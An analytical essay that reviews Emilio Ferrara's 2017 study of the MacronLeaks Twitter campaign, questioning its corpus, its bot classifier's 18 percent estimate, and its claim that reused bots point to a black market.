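# Emilio Ferrara's 2017 study of MacronLeaks, reused Twitter bots and a possible black market

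## The leak, the Twitter data and who shared it

MacronLeaks was the release, on 5 May 2017, of about 21,000 emails and many other files stolen from the campaign staff of French presidential candidate Emmanuel Macron. The name also covers the Twitter campaign that spread the files in the two days before the vote. Emilio Ferrara, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, studied the Twitter campaign in *Disinformation and Social Bot Operations* (2017). In 2016, he and a co-author had estimated that about 15 percent of the Twitter users discussing that year's US presidential election were social bots, meaning accounts run wholly or partly by software.

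The journal First Monday published Ferrara's MacronLeaks paper on 7 August 2017. He labelled about 18 percent of the accounts involved as bots and reported that some of them had campaigned for Donald Trump in 2016 and then stopped tweeting. He suggested that a black market in reusable political bots may exist. His evidence for all of this was a single collection of about 347,000 tweets.

### The leak

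*The “Macron Leaks” Operation* (Jeangène Vilmer, 2019) reconstructs the timeline. France elects its president in two rounds. After the first, on 23 April 2017, the centrist Macron faced Marine Le Pen of the far-right National Front. Hackers had been sending his staff phishing emails (messages that imitate a trusted sender to obtain a password) since December 2016, and they got into the accounts of at least five of his colleagues.

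A separate rumour, #MacronGate, came first. At 7 p.m. on Wednesday 3 May, two hours before the candidates' televised debate, a user with a Latvian internet address posted two documents on 4chan, an anonymous message board. The alt-right, a loose and mainly American far-right movement, gathered there. The documents purported to show that Macron had a company in Nevis and a secret bank account in the Cayman Islands. American far-right accounts took the story to Twitter, where Jack Posobiec, a pro-Trump activist with 111,000 followers, got almost 3,000 retweets for it. Just before 11 p.m. Le Pen said on air that she hoped nobody would find out that Macron had an offshore account. Journalists and researchers soon showed that the documents were forgeries. On Friday morning the same 4chan user promised more.

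On the evening of 5 May, William Craddick, founder of the website Disobedient Media, told his Twitter followers at 7:37 to prepare for a major leak. Links to the files appeared on the text-sharing site PasteBin at 7:59 and on 4chan at 8:35. Craddick tweeted a link at 8:47. Two minutes later, Posobiec tweeted the 4chan thread with the hashtag #MacronLeaks, so people often wrongly credit him with breaking the story. WikiLeaks followed at 9:31, saying it was still checking the contents. The first French users to spread the leak were Le Pen supporters, who joined in after WikiLeaks. The hashtag reached 47,000 tweets in three and a half hours.

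The timing of the release mattered because French law bars campaigning from midnight on Friday until the last polls close at 8 p.m. on Sunday. At 11:56 p.m. on Friday, Macron's team issued a statement saying that the leakers had mixed forged documents with real ones. On Saturday the electoral commission asked the media not to report on the contents. France also warned that republishing the data could be a criminal offence, according to Quartz's *Quelle surprise! Alt-right Americans and internet bots are spreading #MacronLeaks*. On Sunday Macron won with 66.1 percent of the vote.

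### Who stole the files

In April 2017, before the files came out, the Japanese security firm Trend Micro attributed the phishing to APT28, a hacking group linked to the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service. After the leak, analysts found a Russian name in the metadata of some of the spreadsheets. A Russian newspaper connected it to a GRU unit, but a hacker who wanted to frame Russia could have planted the name. Guillaume Poupard, the head of France's cybersecurity agency, said in June that the attack was so simple that practically anyone could have carried it out. Two years later, Jeangène Vilmer judged that the evidence, taken together, pointed to Russia, but France had still not officially blamed anyone.

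On 29 April 2025, in the French Foreign Ministry's *Attribution of cyber attacks on France to the Russian military intelligence service* (2025), France condemned the GRU's use of APT28 and listed "attempts to destabilize the French elections in 2017" among the group's past operations. The statement does not mention the leaked files, Macron's campaign or any Twitter account.

So the attribution does not establish who ran the accounts that Ferrara studied, because unconnected people could have stolen the files, published them and promoted them. Jeangène Vilmer, who leans towards blaming Russia for the theft, traces the early promotion to the American alt-right. He also cites a study by Kevin Limonier and Louis Pétiniaud, who classed only 1.5 percent of 23,036 accounts in the #MacronLeaks conversation as potential active supporters of Russian information activities, although these accounts were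 about twice as active as the rest.

### What Ferrara collected

Ferrara began with 23 search terms, including "Macron", "JeVoteMarine" ("I'm voting Marine") and "FrenchElection". They were split roughly evenly between the two candidates, plus some neutral ones. From 27 April to 7 May 2017, election day, he used Twitter's search interface to collect nearly 17 million tweets containing any of these terms, from about 2 million accounts. The MacronLeaks corpus consists of every collected tweet with at least one of five hashtags: #MacronLeaks, #MacronGate, #SortonsMacron, #Bayrougate and #RejoignezMarine. It contains roughly 347,000 tweets from 99,378 accounts, or about 2 percent of the tweets he had collected.

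The hashtags chosen for the corpus are broader than its name suggests. #SortonsMacron means roughly "let's throw Macron out" and #RejoignezMarine means "join Marine". Going by their wording, both are general slogans that a Le Pen supporter could have used at any point in the election campaign without having heard of a leak. Ferrara dates the start of the MacronLeaks campaign on Twitter to the afternoon of 30 April, but the forged bank documents appeared three days later and the files were published five days later, so the first tweets were about neither.

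The slogans cannot have dominated the corpus, though. In the full dataset, #MacronLeaks appeared in 255,491 tweets and #MacronGate in 93,235. None of the other three hashtags was among the twenty most common, the last of which appeared in 59,421. #MacronGate is a bigger complication. It refers mainly to the offshore-account rumour, which had its own forged documents, and it may account for more than a quarter of the corpus.

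The dataset may also be missing some tweets about the leak, because none of the five hashtags was among the 23 search terms. If Twitter's search matched only whole words, a tweet with #MacronLeaks entered the dataset only when it also contained a term like "Macron" or "#France". This could partly explain why Ferrara counted about a quarter of a million uses of #MacronLeaks, while Jeangène Vilmer reports almost half a million in the first twenty-four hours.

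A hashtag also does not show which side its user is on. Ben Nimmo, a disinformation analyst who was tracking the hashtag that weekend, saw the alt-right's share of the conversation shrink on Saturday as other users mocked the leak or blamed Russia for it. A Macron supporter making fun of the leakers is counted in the corpus the same way as Posobiec. The 18 percent is a share of everyone who used one of the five hashtags, for whatever reason, but Blumenthal and Gersema (2017) described it as a share of MacronLeaks "promoters" in *Why Was MacronLeaks’ Influence Limited in the French Election?*, an announcement from Ferrara's own university.

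### Whether it was disinformation

Ferrara calls MacronLeaks a disinformation campaign, which he defines as a coordinated effort to spread a rumour, meaning unverified information. His definition does not require the information to be false, although most people who hear "disinformation" will assume that it is.

Most of the leaked files were real. Ferrara reports that official investigations concluded the documents were not manufactured. People on 4chan misinterpreted them because they translated them badly and misread French law. Jeangène Vilmer cites a journalist who spent a year on the files and estimated that around 80 percent were genuine. Some of the fakes came from Macron's own team, which had been feeding invented documents to the hackers to waste their time. One email about a secret plan to buy Boeing aircraft was copied to a fictional CIA agent from a French spy comedy.

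The files met the first condition on the weekend of the vote, because nobody could check 15 gigabytes in two days. But any large leak would meet it in its first hours, including one from an honest whistleblower, and would stop meeting it once somebody had checked the files. On 31 July 2017, a week before Ferrara's paper came out, WikiLeaks published 21,075 of the emails as "verified". If WikiLeaks was right, those emails could no longer be disinformation under the definition, though they had not changed since May.

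The case therefore depends mostly on the second condition, for which there is decent evidence. Craddick knew the leak was coming. Pro-Trump forums had posted instructions on how to pass as French and discourage Macron's voters. Jeangène Vilmer thinks this may have been a decentralised effort by like-minded people following shared manuals, which would be a weak form of coordination. Ferrara adds evidence of bots, which is only as reliable as his method for detecting them.

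The label "disinformation campaign" best fits #MacronGate, where somebody forged documents and timed their release to a debate. It also fits the false stories people told about real emails. Jeangène Vilmer applies it to the rumours and forgeries, and treats the hack and the leak as two further parts of the operation. His division seems clearer, because under Ferrara's usage an account can belong to a disinformation campaign without having posted anything false.

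### Who shared it

To find out who took part, Ferrara compared the corpus with a random sample of the same size from the general election tweets.

| Language of tweets | MacronLeaks corpus | General election sample |
|---|---|---|
| English | 177,695 (51%) | 73,409 (21%) |
| French | 135,397 (39%) | 242,422 (70%) |

This is a large difference, and it is the firmest result in this part of the paper. If the sample is typical of the full dataset, the corpus took in about 5 percent of the English-language election tweets of those eleven days and only about 1 percent of the French-language ones. (Most of the activity fell on 5 and 6 May, so both shares would be higher for that weekend alone. At its peak the corpus ran at nearly 300 tweets a minute, against 300 to 1,500 for the general discussion in the daytime.)

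The most common words in the profile descriptions of users in the MacronLeaks corpus were "MAGA" (Trump's slogan "Make America Great Again"), which appeared 17,853 times, and "Trump", which appeared 17,796 times. "Conservative", "patriot" and "god" were also common. Among users who took part only in the general discussion, the most common words were "France" and "politique". Ferrara concludes that the large majority of those involved in MacronLeaks were already interested in American politics and the alt-right agenda.

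Ferrara's word counts do not establish that a majority of these users shared pro-Trump politics. If he counted each profile once, "MAGA" appeared in about 18 percent of the 99,378 accounts, and many of the "Trump" profiles must be the same ones. Other users no doubt shared those politics without using either word, but the counts do not show how many. The third most common word was "France". "Marine2017", a Le Pen campaign slogan, appeared 8,503 times in these profiles and 5,576 times in the comparison group, so the French far right was there too.

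The most shared link in the corpus, with 3,018 tweets, led to an article on the Gateway Pundit, an American far-right site, announcing that WikiLeaks had confirmed the emails as authentic. The second, with 2,766, led to an archived page that Ferrara identifies as the leaked data. The third led to an article on the financial site Zero Hedge that attacked Macron as a "consummate banker puppet". It was dated 25 April, ten days before the leak, so some of what circulated in the corpus was ordinary anti-Macron material. In the general discussion, by contrast, the leading links went to tweets by politicians, above all Le Pen, and to established newspapers such as the Guardian and Le Monde. However, even the top link in the corpus appeared in fewer than one tweet in a hundred.

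### Why the leak had little effect

Ferrara argues that the leak achieved little because the people who engaged with it were mostly foreigners with an existing interest in alt-right topics, and foreigners do not vote in France. He is more certain of this in his abstract, where he writes that the users' prior interests "pinpoint" the reasons for the campaign's scarce success, than in his conclusion, where he writes that they "may be revealing" of those reasons. Blumenthal and Gersema report his view that the English-speaking audience "could be a significant reason".

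A tweet's language does not establish where it was sent from, since a tweet in English can come from Paris and one in French from Montreal or Brussels. Two studies that Jeangène Vilmer cites did look at location, with mixed results. The Belgian researcher Nicolas Vanderbiest found that 76 percent of the 1,654 most involved Twitter accounts were not French, which supports Ferrara on the leading spreaders. But a broader study of online traffic mentioning #MacronLeaks found that on its busiest day 39.5 percent came from France and 35.8 percent from the United States.

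Ferrara writes that the campaign "failed to percolate in the French-speaking Twitter community", which is hard to reconcile with the 135,397 tweets in French, 39 percent of the corpus. Some of those came from critics and some carried only the slogans, but many French speakers clearly knew about the leak. Tweet counts also leave out people who read about the leak without tweeting. Foreign promoters can reach domestic voters even if few of those voters tweet about it. For example, #MacronGate started in English on 4chan, and less than four hours later Le Pen hinted on national television at an offshore account, however the idea had reached her.

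More importantly, nobody in this debate measured an effect on votes. Ferrara had no polling data or voter survey. He inferred from the election result that the effect was small, but the result is a poor guide. Macron had consistently led Le Pen by 20 to 25 points in the polls. For him to lose, at least a tenth of voters would have had to switch from him to Le Pen in under two days. The leak could have taken a point or two from him and the outcome would have looked much the same.

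Jeangène Vilmer offers a longer list of causes, including preparation. The French cybersecurity agency ran a workshop for the political parties in October 2016, after seeing the US Democratic Party hacked, and Macron's staff kept sensitive matters out of their emails from the start. The campaign had publicised hacking attempts for months, and because it had planted fakes among its own files, it could cast doubt on whatever was leaked. Most of the traditional media held back until the vote was over. Le Monde told its readers that it would publish any revelations only after investigating them itself.

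He gives considerable weight to luck and the leakers' mistakes. Macron became a front-runner only in early February, so the hackers had little time, and his career had been too short to give them much to find. The leakers published hours before the campaign silence began, which hampered Macron's defence but also gave them almost no time to spread the story. Some of the forged emails were too crude to believe. He cites Ferrara's finding as an example of cultural clumsiness, since the leakers promoted their material in English to a country that is not known for its foreign languages and whose nationalists dislike American influence.

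Jeangène Vilmer did not measure votes either, and he cannot tell how much each cause contributed. He also directed a research institute of the French armed forces ministry, so he was praising the preparations of a state he worked for. He concedes that Macron would probably have won even with weaker defences, though by a smaller margin. His list of causes is still more convincing than a single cause, partly because it can explain some of what Ferrara found. French newspapers and broadcasters mostly avoided the contents of the leak that weekend, which gave French users less to tweet about, while American sites could publish what they liked. The media's restraint may therefore partly explain the low share of French tweets, which would then not be a separate reason for the leak's failure.

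## How the study told bots from people

Ferrara had to label 99,378 accounts as bots or people without looking at each one. The obvious tool was Botometer (formerly BotOrNot), a public bot detector he had helped develop. It computes more than a thousand measurements from an account's profile, contacts, timing and language, and combines them into a score for how likely the account is to be a bot.

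Ferrara had two reasons for not using Botometer. It requests fresh data from Twitter for every account, and Twitter limited these requests so tightly that he could have checked only a few thousand accounts. He wanted to classify all two million in his election dataset. Twitter also returned no data about suspended or deleted accounts, and many of those that most interested him had disappeared soon after the election. So he built a simpler classifier that needed only the data he had already saved.

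### The classifier

The classifier uses ten features of an account. Five are counts of tweets posted, followers, accounts followed, tweets liked, and public lists that other users have added the account to. The other five are whether the account has the default profile, location data switched on, the default background image, and Twitter's "verified" badge, and whether it is private. None of the ten features covers what an account tweeted or how quickly.

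Ferrara chose the account features he used to identify bots because earlier work, including his own, had found that bots often keep the default profile, lack location data and have few followers for the number of accounts they follow.

Ferrara trained his classifiers on two existing collections of labelled examples, with more than five thousand examples each of bots and humans. One came from the Botometer project and the other from the Italian computer scientist Stefano Cresci and his colleagues. Ferrara compared several kinds of model by ten-fold cross-validation. He split the examples into ten equal parts, trained each model on nine and tested it on the tenth, repeating this until each part had served once as the test. Each model's final score was the average of its ten tests.

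Ferrara reports two measures of the model's performance. Accuracy is the share of test accounts that the model labels correctly. AUC-ROC is the chance that it gives a randomly chosen bot a higher bot score than a randomly chosen human. Guessing would give an AUC-ROC of 50 percent.

The best model, a random forest (which lets many decision trees vote), reached 93 percent accuracy and 92 percent AUC-ROC. Ferrara chose logistic regression instead, with 92 and 89 percent, because it was more than ten times faster than nearly all the others. Logistic regression multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results to a constant, and converts the total into a probability:

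p(bot) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + b₁₀x₁₀))

Here the x's are the ten features, b₀ is the constant, and the other b's are the features' weights. Ferrara retrained this model on all the labelled examples and ran it on the two million accounts.

### What the 18 percent means

The classifier flagged 18,324 of the 99,378 accounts in the MacronLeaks corpus, or about 18 percent. Flagged accounts posted an average of 2.86 tweets each in the corpus and the rest posted 3.81, so the flagged accounts produced about one tweet in seven.

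The 18 percent figure cannot show that MacronLeaks was unusually automated, because Ferrara gives no figure for ordinary election tweets. He classified everyone in the election dataset but reports results only for the MacronLeaks corpus, leaving the rest for later because checking the labels would take too much manual work. He calls the 18 percent "extremely consistent" with the roughly 15 percent he had found in the 2016 US election discussion, but that earlier figure came from Botometer, a related detector, and the two may agree because they make the same mistakes.

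An accuracy of 92 percent also does not mean that 92 percent of the flagged accounts were bots. If most accounts in the corpus belonged to people, even a small error rate among them produces many false positives. As an illustration, suppose that the classifier wrongly flags 8 percent of humans and misses 8 percent of bots. (Ferrara reports only the overall accuracy, so this split is an assumption.) If B is the number of real bots, then:

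0.92 × B + 0.08 × (99,378 − B) = 18,324

This gives about 12,350 real bots, which would be about 12 percent of the accounts in the corpus. The classifier would have caught about 11,360 of them. The other 6,960 or so accounts it flagged, 38 percent of all flagged accounts, would be people.

The estimated number of real bots depends heavily on how often the classifier mistook people for bots. In May 2017 The Daily Beast, an American news site, reported that Botometer's developers had found that it wrongly flagged 15 percent of humans and missed 11 percent of bots. At those rates, 18,324 flags would imply about 4,600 real bots in the corpus, and more than three-quarters of the flagged accounts would be people. A classifier that wrongly flagged 18.4 percent of humans would have produced Ferrara's result from a corpus with no bots.

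Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020), in *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, did a similar calculation with real Botometer scores. They collected scores for 4,134 accounts, including American and German politicians and openly labelled bots, and resampled them to imitate a population with 15 percent bots. At a strict cut-off taken from an earlier study, 41 percent of the flagged accounts were human, and Botometer still missed about 80 percent of the bots. They also explain that a detector can have a good AUC-ROC and still make this many errors, because AUC-ROC compares bots with humans in pairs and is therefore the same whether bots make up half the population or one percent of it.

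### The hand check

Ferrara looked up the 15 flagged accounts with the most tweets in the corpus. By the end of May 2017, Twitter had suspended seven and "quarantined" two by putting a warning step in front of their content. Owners had deleted four more. The last two were still active, and he accepts that they may be mistakes. He counts the other 13 as correct, which gives 87 percent, and considers this compatible with the cross-validation result.

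The check is a poor test of the 18 percent because the fifteen accounts were unusually active. They had posted between 92 and 737 tweets each, while the other 18,309 flagged accounts averaged fewer than three. The classifier could be right about nearly all the heavy posters and still be wrong about most of the rest. Ferrara adds that further inspection of highly ranked accounts gave consistent results, but those accounts were heavy posters too. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser recommend checking a random sample by hand.

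An account can also disappear without being a bot. Ferrara notes that Twitter suspends users for sharing content that breaks its rules. Two of the deleted accounts were called Vote_Marine and 07_mai_2017 (the date of the election), so their owners had an obvious reason to close them after the vote. He does not report how many of the most active accounts in the "human" group had also disappeared. If a similar number had, the disappearances are not evidence of automation.

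The account details are better evidence. Four of the fifteen had names ending in "2020" and almost identical statistics: 203 to 221 tweets in the corpus, 10 to 15 followers, 81 to 88 accounts followed, and 570 to 575 likes. Ferrara found three less active accounts that behaved the same way, and seven with names ending in "_1337", hacker spelling for "elite". A person could run several accounts by hand, but would be unlikely to end up with almost the same number of likes on each. So there is good reason to think that some accounts in the corpus were bots, but these fourteen are far fewer than the 18,324 that the study classified as bots.

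### Comparing the bots with the humans

Ferrara also compared the averages of the two groups:

| Average per account | Flagged accounts | Other accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Tweets in the corpus | 2.86 | 3.81 |
| Followers | 1,382 | 2,510 |
| Accounts followed | 1,058 | 1,403 |
| Tweets liked | 228 | 13,774 |
| Public lists | 7.42 | 77.64 |

Ferrara presents this comparison as part of a "rigorous and thorough assessment" of the bot detection, but most of it is circular. Followers, accounts followed, likes and lists are four of the ten features that the classifier used to separate the groups. Groups separated by these features will differ on them, and a significance test will confirm the difference, even if the groups are not bots and people.

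The table is more useful for inferring how the classifier worked. The sixtyfold gap in likes suggests that the classifier relied heavily on likes. If so, it would have been especially likely to mistake people who had just joined Twitter, or who rarely liked anything, for bots.

The number of tweets in the corpus was not one of the ten features, so that comparison is not circular in the same way. Ferrara found the result surprising, since earlier studies had described bots as posting constantly. He suggests that these bots were trying to "fly under the radars" to avoid suspension. A simpler explanation is that many of the flagged accounts belonged to people who did not use Twitter much. This works only if the wrongly flagged people tweeted less than other people, which seems likely given how few tweets the flagged accounts had liked. The accounts Ferrara checked by hand also count against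 his explanation, since they were conspicuous. Vote_Marine, for example, posted 737 tweets. Nobody checked the quiet accounts by hand.

He also saw that spikes in tweets from flagged accounts often came slightly before spikes from humans, "suggesting that bots can trigger cascades of disinformation". He judged this from a minute-by-minute chart and reports no statistical test. Even if the pattern is real, both groups could have been reacting to the same WikiLeaks tweet, which software can retweet within seconds but people take minutes to notice.

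A better test would be to count how often people retweeted the flagged accounts. Ferrara lists ten flagged accounts that humans frequently retweeted, which got 750 retweets in total. The most successful, @Yhesum, got 291. The Daily Beast counted 19,138 retweets of WikiLeaks in the first thirteen hours alone. Bots can also have effects that retweet counts miss, such as pushing a hashtag into Twitter's list of trending topics, but these counts are not evidence that bots were driving what people shared.

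### The dispute over bot detection

Some critics think that this kind of research has mostly counted people as bots. Florian Gallwitz, a computer scientist, and Michael Kreil, a data journalist, made the case in a 2019 newspaper article, *The Social Bot Fairy Tale*. They describe writing to the three followers of a German research institute who had the highest Botometer scores. All three, a professor, a scientist and a publisher's reader, wrote back.

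Gallwitz and Kreil later checked Botometer's results more systematically in *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies* (2022). They repeated a study of German political parties' followers, examined 109 of the accounts that Botometer flagged, and found no bots. Among 121 flagged accounts from a study of vaccine tweets, they found 116 humans and five harmless accounts with some automation. They conclude that they have "yet to see a single credible example of a malicious social bot".

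Much of their evidence applies only to Botometer. In April 2018 it misclassified 47 percent of the US Congress members on Twitter, and it gave very high bot scores to accounts that had tweeted only once. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser found that it did worse on German accounts than on American ones, and that its scores for the same account changed from day to day. Ferrara's classifier used no language features and worked from saved data. It also used the verified badge, which would have helped it recognise politicians and journalists. Its error rates could be higher or lower than Botometer's.

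Their theoretical objection does reach his classifier, and they say explicitly that it covers "similar tools". Any such classifier contains an assumption about how common bots are, which is the very thing the researcher wants to measure. In logistic regression the assumption comes from the mix of training examples and sits in the constant, b₀. Suppose that half of the training examples were bots but only 15 percent of the accounts in the corpus were. An account that the model rates as 50 percent likely to be a bot would then really have about a 15 percent chance of being one, and the model would have to rate it at 85 percent before "bot" became the better guess. Without a correction, it flags too many people. (The 15 percent is itself shaky. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser took it from Botometer's developers, who, according to Gallwitz and Kreil, had estimated it with an earlier version of Botometer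 and not checked the results by hand.)

The training data are another problem. Kreil (2019) objected that the "bots" used to train Botometer were mostly spam accounts, which the researchers who collected them had not called bots. The same objection may apply to the examples Ferrara took from the Botometer project.

The evidence about his other training set is more direct. In *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets*, Hays, Schutzman and colleagues (2023) separated its bots from its humans with 98 percent accuracy using a single yes-or-no question. One question that worked was whether the account had tweeted the word "earthquake", because the human accounts came from a project on natural disasters. Ferrara's classifier did not use the text of tweets, so it could not have relied on this shortcut. It still learned to recognise humans partly from people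 who had tweeted about earthquakes, and bots partly from accounts that advertised jobs, Amazon products and a candidate for mayor of Rome.

Hays and colleagues also trained models on one dataset and tested them on others, using only the numbers of tweets, followers, accounts followed and lists, all of which are among Ferrara's ten features. Most did no better than guessing. One exception was a model trained on all the other datasets and tested on accounts that had tweeted about the 2018 US midterm elections, which is fairly close to Ferrara's case. It averaged 77 percent across bots and humans, much better than guessing but well below 92 percent.

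Ferrara knew that bots are harder to detect on Twitter than in tests. He expected his classifier to work there anyway because it was simple and its training data mixed several types of bot. A simple model is less prone to memorising quirks of individual accounts, but it can still fail if the training accounts are not typical. The earthquake question, for example, is about as simple as a classifier can get, but it would be useless on the MacronLeaks corpus.

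Cresci, Yang and colleagues (2023) fault both sides in *Demystifying Misconceptions in Social Bots Research*. They are partly defending their own work, since the group includes developers of Botometer and the compiler of Ferrara's second training set. They accuse Gallwitz and Kreil of condemning a whole field on the evidence of one detector and of changing their criteria along the way, for example by counting accounts that post news headlines automatically as human. They also object that the pair sometimes left out suspended accounts. This seriously limits how well Gallwitz and Kreil's findings apply to MacronLeaks, where the most suspicious accounts had disappeared.

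Cresci and colleagues argue, against Hays and colleagues, that nobody can collect a representative sample of bots because the people who run them are trying to hide. This seems right, but it does not help Ferrara. If the known bots are not typical, a high score on them is weak evidence that a method can detect the unknown ones. Cresci and colleagues themselves call such scores only a proxy for real-world performance and recommend checking some of the labels by hand. They also warn against using the verified badge where it influenced how researchers chose or labelled the training accounts. Ferrara used the badge, but it is unclear whether it influenced his data in this way.

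Account data can still be useful for finding bots. Yang, Varol and colleagues (2019), in *Scalable and Generalizable Social Bot Detection through Data Selection*, built a detector from a small amount of account data and tested it on datasets it had not trained on. They found that training on a well-chosen part of their data worked better than training on all of it. Ferrara trained on everything he had and reports no test on unfamiliar datasets. *Generalizable Social Bot Detection via Multi-Granularity Summarization and Domain-Invariant Learning* (2026) still treats accuracy on such datasets as a central challenge.

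The critics are more convincing about prevalence, because a figure like 18 percent needs to be verified by checking a random sample by hand, and Ferrara's was not checked this way. Their broader claim, that there may be no malicious bots at all, is less convincing here because other people were watching the same accounts.

### What other observers found

The Daily Beast used Botometer to score the 49,472 accounts that used #MacronLeaks in the first thirteen hours and, for comparison, accounts tweeting about the basketball player Draymond Green. The median score was 36 out of 100 for #MacronLeaks tweets and 26 for basketball tweets. Accounts with scores of 25 or less, the most human-looking, posted 12 percent of the #MacronLeaks tweets and 52 percent of the basketball ones. The article concluded that the campaign was full of bots.

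But accounts scoring above 80, the most obvious bots, contributed "virtually nothing" to #MacronLeaks, yet posted 14 percent of the basketball tweets. So most of the difference came from accounts in the middle of the scale, where Botometer is least reliable. Basketball fans are also a strange comparison group for people arguing about a foreign election at night, and another political hashtag would have been better. Since the article relied on Botometer, which Ferrara helped develop, it is not fully independent support for his result.

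The most independent evidence comes from Ben Nimmo of the Digital Forensic Research Lab at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank. In *Why Bot Makers Dream of Electric Sheep* (2017), he singled out @DonTreadOnMemes, which posted 294 tweets on #MacronLeaks in three and a half hours, or one every 43 seconds. Each consisted of a Twitter address and a string of hashtags. Someone could have pasted those tweets by hand, but automation is much more likely. The account is also second on Ferrara's list of the most active flagged accounts, so Nimmo and Ferrara identified it as a bot using different methods. Nimmo also saw accounts he called "cyborgs", which posted hundreds of tweets in a few hours, nearly all retweets, with an occasional message of their own.

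Nimmo gives bots a smaller role than Ferrara does. In his account, people with large followings started the hashtag, and other people boosted it and harassed critics. Bots added volume only after that. @DonTreadOnMemes had 24 followers, so hardly anyone would have seen its tweets directly. It was mainly useful for adding to the number of tweets that put #MacronLeaks on Twitter's trending lists.

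## Reused accounts and the suggested black market

Some of the accounts in the MacronLeaks corpus were very probably bots. Ferrara's suggestion of a black market also depends on the claim that some of them had already been used in the 2016 US election.

### What Ferrara reports

The claim rests mainly on two passages in the preprint, which Ferrara posted online before publication. In one, he writes that some flagged accounts were created in early November 2016, shortly before the US election, supported alt-right messages for a week, then "went dark" until early May 2017. In the other, he writes that he checked many profiles by hand and found that some flagged accounts had taken part in alt-right campaigns before the US election and had also been labelled as bots in his study of that election.

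Ferrara says only that "some" accounts were reused. He gives no count, names none of them, and shows no record of when any of them tweeted. He says he will provide "some evidence" in his closing discussion, but there he only repeats the claim and adds that his work is the first to identify such bots. He is more cautious about the market in his abstract, where he suggests only its "possible existence". He kept that wording when he last revised the paper's page on SSRN, a research-sharing site, six days after publication.

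He does name 22 flagged accounts for other reasons, and several look as if someone made them for the French vote. Vote_Marine, 07_mai_2017 and protegerlepeupl ("protect the people", cut to Twitter's limit of fifteen characters) are obvious cases. A name is weak evidence, because the owner of an old account can rename it and keep its followers. But Ferrara also writes that a few of the ten often-retweeted accounts had almost no followers when they first appeared, and that his manual checks suggested somebody had created them specifically to spread MacronLeaks. So at least some of the operators used new accounts.

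Ferrara later gave a rough figure for the reuse, writing in *Bots, elections, and social media*, an overview of his election studies, that "several hundreds" of bots came from the 2016 US election. Even 900 would be less than 5 percent of the 18,324 accounts he flagged in the corpus. The news site ThinkProgress reported about one in five, but that figure does not appear in the preprint. Elsewhere in the overview, Ferrara writes only that hundreds of bots from the French election "were also present" in the American discussion. This is a weaker claim because an account can appear in both discussions without anyone repurposing it.

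### The comparison with 2016

Bessi and Ferrara (2016), in *Social Bots Distort the 2016 US Presidential Election Online Discussion*, studied 20.7 million tweets from nearly 2.8 million accounts, collected between 16 September and 21 October 2016. They could not run Botometer on that many accounts, so they tested the 50,000 most active. Botometer classified 7,183 of these as likely bots.

The 15 percent from 2016 is therefore a share of the busiest 2 percent of accounts, while the 18 percent for MacronLeaks is a share of all users in the corpus, so the similarity between the two figures means even less than it seemed to.

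The dates are a bigger problem for the claim of reuse. An account created in November could not appear in data that ended on 21 October, so Ferrara must be describing two different sets of accounts. The bots from the 2016 study had been very active for weeks, averaging 324 tweets each in that dataset. He reports finding some of them in the MacronLeaks corpus but does not say that they had been silent in between. He does say that the accounts created in November fell silent, but the 2016 study could not have labelled them as bots.

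In his closing discussion, he combines the two into one story, in which bots supported the alt-right in 2016, became inactive after 8 November and returned for the French election. He may have had more American data covering November, but he does not describe any.

Some accounts would appear in both the 2016 US election and MacronLeaks even if nobody reused a bot. MacronLeaks attracted many Americans who had followed Trump's campaign, and people who tweet about one election often tweet about the next. *Evolution of bot and human behavior during elections* (Luceri, Deb and colleagues, 2019), which Ferrara co-wrote, followed accounts from the 2016 US election to the 2018 midterms. The cleaned data contained about 245,000 accounts that were active in both, roughly a quarter of the accounts in the 2018 dataset. Botometer classified only 12.6 percent of them as bots. Since more than 200,000 apparently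 human accounts were active in two elections, it is not surprising that a few hundred flagged accounts appeared in both the 2016 election and MacronLeaks.

The labels do not settle whether those few hundred were bots, since two such closely related detectors could have made the same mistakes.

The creation dates are also less striking than they seem. If the 99,378 accounts in the corpus had joined Twitter at an even rate since its launch in 2006, about 175 would have joined each week. The actual rate varied, but a group with so many Trump supporters probably includes a disproportionate number of people who joined just before his election. Ferrara would need to show that the flagged accounts from that week were unusually numerous or behaved alike.

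### From reuse to a market

An account can serve two campaigns in several ways, and only two of them involve a market:

| What happened to the account | Who controls it in the second campaign | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| The operator kept it | The same person or group, for their own purposes | The same software and habits throughout |
| The operator rented it out | The same operator or a paying client | A contract, a payment, or work for clients with nothing in common |
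| The operator sold it | A new owner | An advertisement or price list, a payment, or a sudden change of name, language and software |
| Somebody hijacked it | An intruder | A complaint from the owner, or years of ordinary tweets before the change |

Ferrara's argument for a black market needs four things to be true:

1. The accounts were automated.
2. The same accounts served both campaigns.
3. They were silent in between.
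4. Sale or hire explains this better than the alternatives.

Given the classifier's error rate, any one account it flagged may not have been automated. The classifier was also likely to misjudge accounts like those from November. A person could have joined Twitter to support Trump, lost interest after he won, and logged in again when the French election was in the news. The classifier could easily have flagged such an occasional user as a bot, and the account's history would look exactly like the one Ferrara describes.

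It is easier to believe that the same accounts took part both times. Every Twitter account has a permanent identification number, so matching accounts across two datasets is simple and reliable. If Ferrara matched them by this number, the accounts are the same ones. Whether they served a campaign each time depends on what they tweeted, which readers know only from his description.

The accounts' silence is hard to establish. Almost all of it falls in the gap between Ferrara's American and French data, so neither dataset can show whether an account tweeted during that gap. He would have needed to look at each account's own page. Twitter had removed many of the flagged accounts by the time he checked them, and he does not say whether he saw their earlier tweets. Even a page that was still online could be misleading, because its owner might have deleted six months of tweets.

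Ferrara believed that several hundred bots had campaigned for Trump, stopped, and started again against Macron, and he thought this pointed to a black market. He told VICE, for *The Same Twitter Bots That Helped Trump Tried to Sink Macron*, that there were "way too many coincidences here" to rule out places where organisations with enough resources can get access to networks of bots.

The coincidences are better evidence that somebody controlled the accounts together than that the accounts passed to a new owner. Ben Nimmo, the analyst who had tracked #MacronLeaks on the night, made this point in the same article. He thought the accounts might have been for hire, but that "the same actor who supported Trump in November" might equally have decided to support Le Pen.

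Nimmo's alternative seems the better explanation. Trump and Le Pen appealed to the same online movement, and Ferrara told VICE that "the alt-right narrative was the same". An activist with a few hundred bots would have wanted to use them in both elections, even without payment. A market would be much more plausible if the accounts had promoted clients with opposing or unrelated aims.

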